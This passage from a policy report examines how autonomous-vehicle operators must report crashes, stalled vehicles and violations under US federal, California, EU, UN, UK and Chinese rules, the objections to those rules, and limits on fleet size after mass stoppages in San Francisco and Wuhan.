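An investigator who has both the district's list and the operator's own could also estimate how many cases neither of them found. If the lists contain *a* and *b* cases, and *m* cases are on both, the total is roughly

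*N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

Suppose the operator's monitoring had found 24 cases in Austin, 12 of them also among the district's 19. The estimated total would be 38. The two lists together contain 31 different cases, so about seven would be on neither list. The method assumes the two lists are independent. If both tend to include the most obvious violations, the true total is higher.

Few other fleets have outside observers like these. In a warehouse, the operator owns both the robots and the cameras. The systems that AI agents act on can sometimes fill this role, as when PyPI removed a malicious package long before Anthropic noticed it.

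### What US operators have to report

None of the Austin cases had to appear in a federal crash report, because none involved a collision. The main federal rule is an order NHTSA first issued in 2021. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), it applies to 106 named companies and covers crashes on public roads in which the automated system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it.

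A company has five calendar days to report a crash if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag deployed, a vehicle needed towing, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. It must report a lesser crash by the 15th of the following month if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, the automated vehicle was the only one involved, or the automated vehicle struck something. Both deadlines run from when the company has "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story. NHTSA publishes the reports every month, without personal details or information that companies may claim as confidential.

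The rule works quickly when there is a crash. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report on January 28. NHTSA's *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) shows that the agency also opened an investigation on January 28, to examine, among other things, whether the car had been cautious enough. In the Atlanta school bus case, which involved no crash, NHTSA opened its investigation 25 days after the event, and only after the press had reported it.

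California now requires reports of some events other than crashes, under rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) announced on April 28 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Until then, the DMV had learned of stalled robotaxis only from social media and the news, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

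Operators must now report every "vehicle immobilization" to the DMV, including how long the vehicle was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. They must also state whether several of their vehicles were immobilized at the same time. Reporting rules rarely cover fleet-level properties like this. Operators must report system failures and total miles as well, so the DMV can calculate rates. For vehicles still in testing, they must report hard braking on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or more.

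The definition of an immobilisation leaves a large gap because it excludes cars that eventually drive on by themselves. It covers only a driverless car that stops in a traffic lane and can't continue until someone retrieves it or drives it, in person or remotely. Fewer than 64 of the 1,593 long stops during the San Francisco blackout would have met this definition. An operator would not have to file an immobilisation report if its car blocked an ambulance for half an hour and then drove away by itself.

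California also gave police a way to record traffic violations by cars with no driver to ticket. An officer can issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance", which the company must pass to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a clear danger of injury. The power began on July 1, 2026, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026), though the Assembly's paper gives January 1. The officer leaves the notice in the car with the registration papers. The police don't have to send the DMV a copy, so the DMV depends on the company to forward it.

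The notice carries no set penalty. Koopman doubts that this matters much, because a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a big company (ABC7 News, *Driverless cars can now get citations*). He sees some validity in the argument that keeping a record of violations is enough, but the argument is less convincing because the DMV doesn't have its own copy of that record.

### Reporting rules in other countries

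| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, federal | Crashes above set thresholds | NHTSA, which publishes most of the data | In force since 2021, narrowed in 2025 |
| California | Crashes, immobilised vehicles, system failures; also total miles | State DMV | Approved in April 2026 |
| European Union | Critical and non-critical occurrences | Approval authorities | In force since 2022 |
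| UN regulation | Critical and significant occurrences | National approval authorities | Not yet in force |
| United Kingdom | Depends on regulations under a 2024 act | Government and its inspectors | Full start planned for 2027 |
| China | Deaths, serious injuries and wrecked vehicles in road tests | Provincial and city authorities | Trial rules from 2021, new national standard planned |

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. A UK government memorandum explains that manufacturers must report both critical and non-critical occurrences in service to the approval authorities. This requirement is broader than the American order, which covers only crashes, but the reports go to officials, whereas anyone can download the American data.

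In June 2026, a UN forum in Geneva voted for the first global rules on fully automated vehicles. The Japanese co-chair of the group that drafted them said they rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, written safety case and reports on vehicles in service (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026). Reporting therefore matters more than it would under rules that require a car to pass a fixed test. Manufacturers will have to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*.

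No company has to do so yet. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on July 30. It will become binding at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of the countries in the underlying 1958 agreement object within six months of the notice. The United States, Canada and China don't belong to that agreement. They voted for the same rules under a separate 1998 agreement, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own process for adopting the rules but can decline in writing.

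In October documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission proposes amendments that would add an emergency recovery plan for fleet-level failures and rules on the confidentiality of reported data. The British delegation objects that the definition of a "critical occurrence" contradicts itself, and suggests possible requirements for what a vehicle must do when remote support doesn't arrive. Both the recovery plan and the remote-support proposal address problems that had already occurred in San Francisco and Wuhan.

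Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents and makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify safety information. The government planned to bring the act fully into effect in the second half of 2027. The detailed reporting duties depend on regulations made under the act.

China's 2021 trial rules for road tests set the shortest deadline, requiring companies to report a crash within 24 hours if it killed or seriously injured someone or wrecked a vehicle. It isn't clear that a mass stoppage without injuries, like the one in Wuhan, would meet that condition. A Chinese delegate told the UN negotiators in January that her country's regulation builds on the UN draft but adds more detailed provisions.

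### Objections to mandatory reporting

Critics of the American reports point out that crash counts are misleading without the number of miles driven. Since 2021, companies have reported 1,352 crashes of automated vehicles in California, 435 in Arizona and 237 in Texas, according to the Assembly's paper. These figures don't show where the cars are safest because they don't account for the miles driven in each state. Comparing years is also difficult because NHTSA narrowed the reporting criteria in June 2025 and keeps the older files in a separate archive.

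Some of the organisations that commented on NHTSA's plan to renew the order for three years proposed adding mileage to the required reports. The agency refused, saying that the order is an early-warning mechanism, not a basis for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage once it investigates. This is reasonable for a single alarming event, such as a car hitting a child outside a school, which regulators can investigate without mileage data. But they need that data to tell whether a gradual rise in incidents is due to a growing fleet or a less safe one. California's new mileage reports provide it for that state.

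Companies object that reports expose trade secrets. The federal order lets them keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the description of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, replied that the details of a crash on a public road should rarely be confidential. NHTSA answered that federal law binds it and that it can't share the confidential items even with state governments.

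The missing software version does the most harm to statistical work, because without it outsiders can't tell whether crashes became more frequent after an update. Companies could keep the version secret and still allow this analysis by replacing it with a code shared by every car running that release.

Under-reporting is harder to fix. Companies have to report a crash only once they have "notice" of it, and Consumer Reports criticises this rule because a company that doesn't collect crash data learns of fewer crashes. It cites NTSB's investigation of two fatal crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from a social media post, and of the Philadelphia crash after a month, when federal investigators contacted it. The company was collecting telemetry but had not designed its programs to transmit crash data. Consumer Reports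 wants NHTSA to require any company that can monitor its vehicles to identify and report their crashes.

NHTSA kept the definition. It replied that notice can come from any source and that the agency also checks police reports, news stories and complaints. Those checks work for fatal crashes, which somebody always notices, but less well for minor ones. The problem is probably smaller for robotaxis than for privately owned cars like Ford's, because the operator gets a damaged car back and, as NHTSA notes, automated vehicles tend to record more. But companies still have an incentive not to look hard for crashes, because if two companies are equally safe, the one that looks harder will report more crashes and appear more dangerous.

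Some commenters wanted independent verification of the reports, including cryptographic audit records. NHTSA considered this outside the order's scope and feared it would delay reports the agency needs while the evidence is fresh. But operators could deposit fingerprints of their logs with a third party every day without delaying crash reports, because the deposits would be separate.

The burden of reporting is modest so far. NHTSA estimates two hours per report and 19,208 hours a year for about 110 companies, or roughly a month of one person's work per company each year. Reporting near-misses would add much more work, and NHTSA declined to require it. Near-miss data could still be useful, as a European Commission analysis in the October documents suggests. In recordings with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, a measure based on the distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from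 normal driving with a score of 0.883. If an analyst picks one crash and one stretch of normal driving at random, the measure ranks the crash as riskier about 88% of the time. That is good enough to track a fleet's average from month to month, but requiring a written report each time the measure flagged a risk would overwhelm the regulator with false alarms.

Databases compiled from the news can't replace any of this. The OECD's *Baidu Robotaxi System Failure Strands Passengers in Wuhan*, an incident entry with an AI-generated summary, puts the number of stopped cars at over 100, which adds little to the press reports.

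### Licence pauses and limits on fleet size

After the Wuhan outage, China paused new licences for autonomous-driving pilots nationwide, according to S&P Global's *Mainland China halts new Level 4 robo-taxi licenses*, and the share prices of Chinese robotaxi companies fell. It is unclear whether the pause has ended.

Such a pause gives investigators time and keeps any shared weakness from spreading to more vehicles. But it also holds back companies that had no part in the failure, and it doesn't affect cars already on the road. In Wuhan, the separate suspension of Apollo Go's service took those cars off the streets.

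California's regulators faced a similar choice with Cruise in August 2023, when its cars were freezing at junctions and blocking emergency crews. The DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, so it negotiated a voluntary 50% cut in the fleet. Under the new rules, it can order a smaller fleet in a particular area, shorter hours, fewer types of road or a person in the car. Cutting a fleet limits how many vehicles can fail together, but it doesn't change how each one drives. A Cruise car dragged a pedestrian less than two months after the company agreed to the cut.

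Koopman and Cummings want regulators to act before a failure. In Insurance Journal, they proposed extra permit requirements for large fleets, which would make operators show that they can handle large-scale failures. The blackout supports their proposal, since Waymo began to adapt its confirmation requests to a larger fleet only after the requests had caused a backlog. A size threshold would have forced someone to review that procedure earlier. The case for such requirements will grow stronger if fleets expand as forecast. CTV News cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 8,000 robotaxis in China and the United States in 2025 and a forecast of 700,000 to three million worldwide by 2035.

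The main weakness of such a rule is that fleet size is a crude measure of danger. Three thousand robotaxis spread over ten cities can do less damage in one blackout than 800 in a single district. A small operator may also be worse prepared, because it lacks a large shared pool of remote staff. Companies could avoid the rule by stopping just below the threshold or dividing a fleet between subsidiaries. If Waymo's estimate of the injury crashes it prevents is right, delaying the deployment of 1,000 cars would also mean roughly three more such crashes a week.

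Regulators have nevertheless set or proposed requirements that depend on the number of vehicles or drones. The European Commission decided that it needed additional technical requirements before it could allow vehicles with automated valet parking to be approved in unlimited numbers. In August 2025, the US Federal Aviation Administration proposed rules for drones that fly beyond their pilots' sight. A delivery company with an ordinary permit could have at most 100 active drones. A company with more would need a certificate, which requires a formal safety management system.

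A threshold for robotaxis would work better if it counted the vehicles in one city that could stop for the same reason. The permit could then require the operator to show, in a drill, how fast it can answer requests and clear junctions with the number of cars it wants to run.

Some rules are harder for larger fleets to meet, even though they set no size threshold. Since July 2026, California has required operators to answer emergency crews' calls within 30 seconds. A company with ten cars can do that with one phone, but Waymo would have needed far more staff or better systems to do so during the blackout.

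Similar federal requirements are further off. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reported in July that the Trump administration was working on safety requirements for how automated vehicles behave on the road. NHTSA is also updating its guidance, which will be voluntary and may include chapters on remote assistance and fleet operations. It is accepting comments until at least July 31, 2027.
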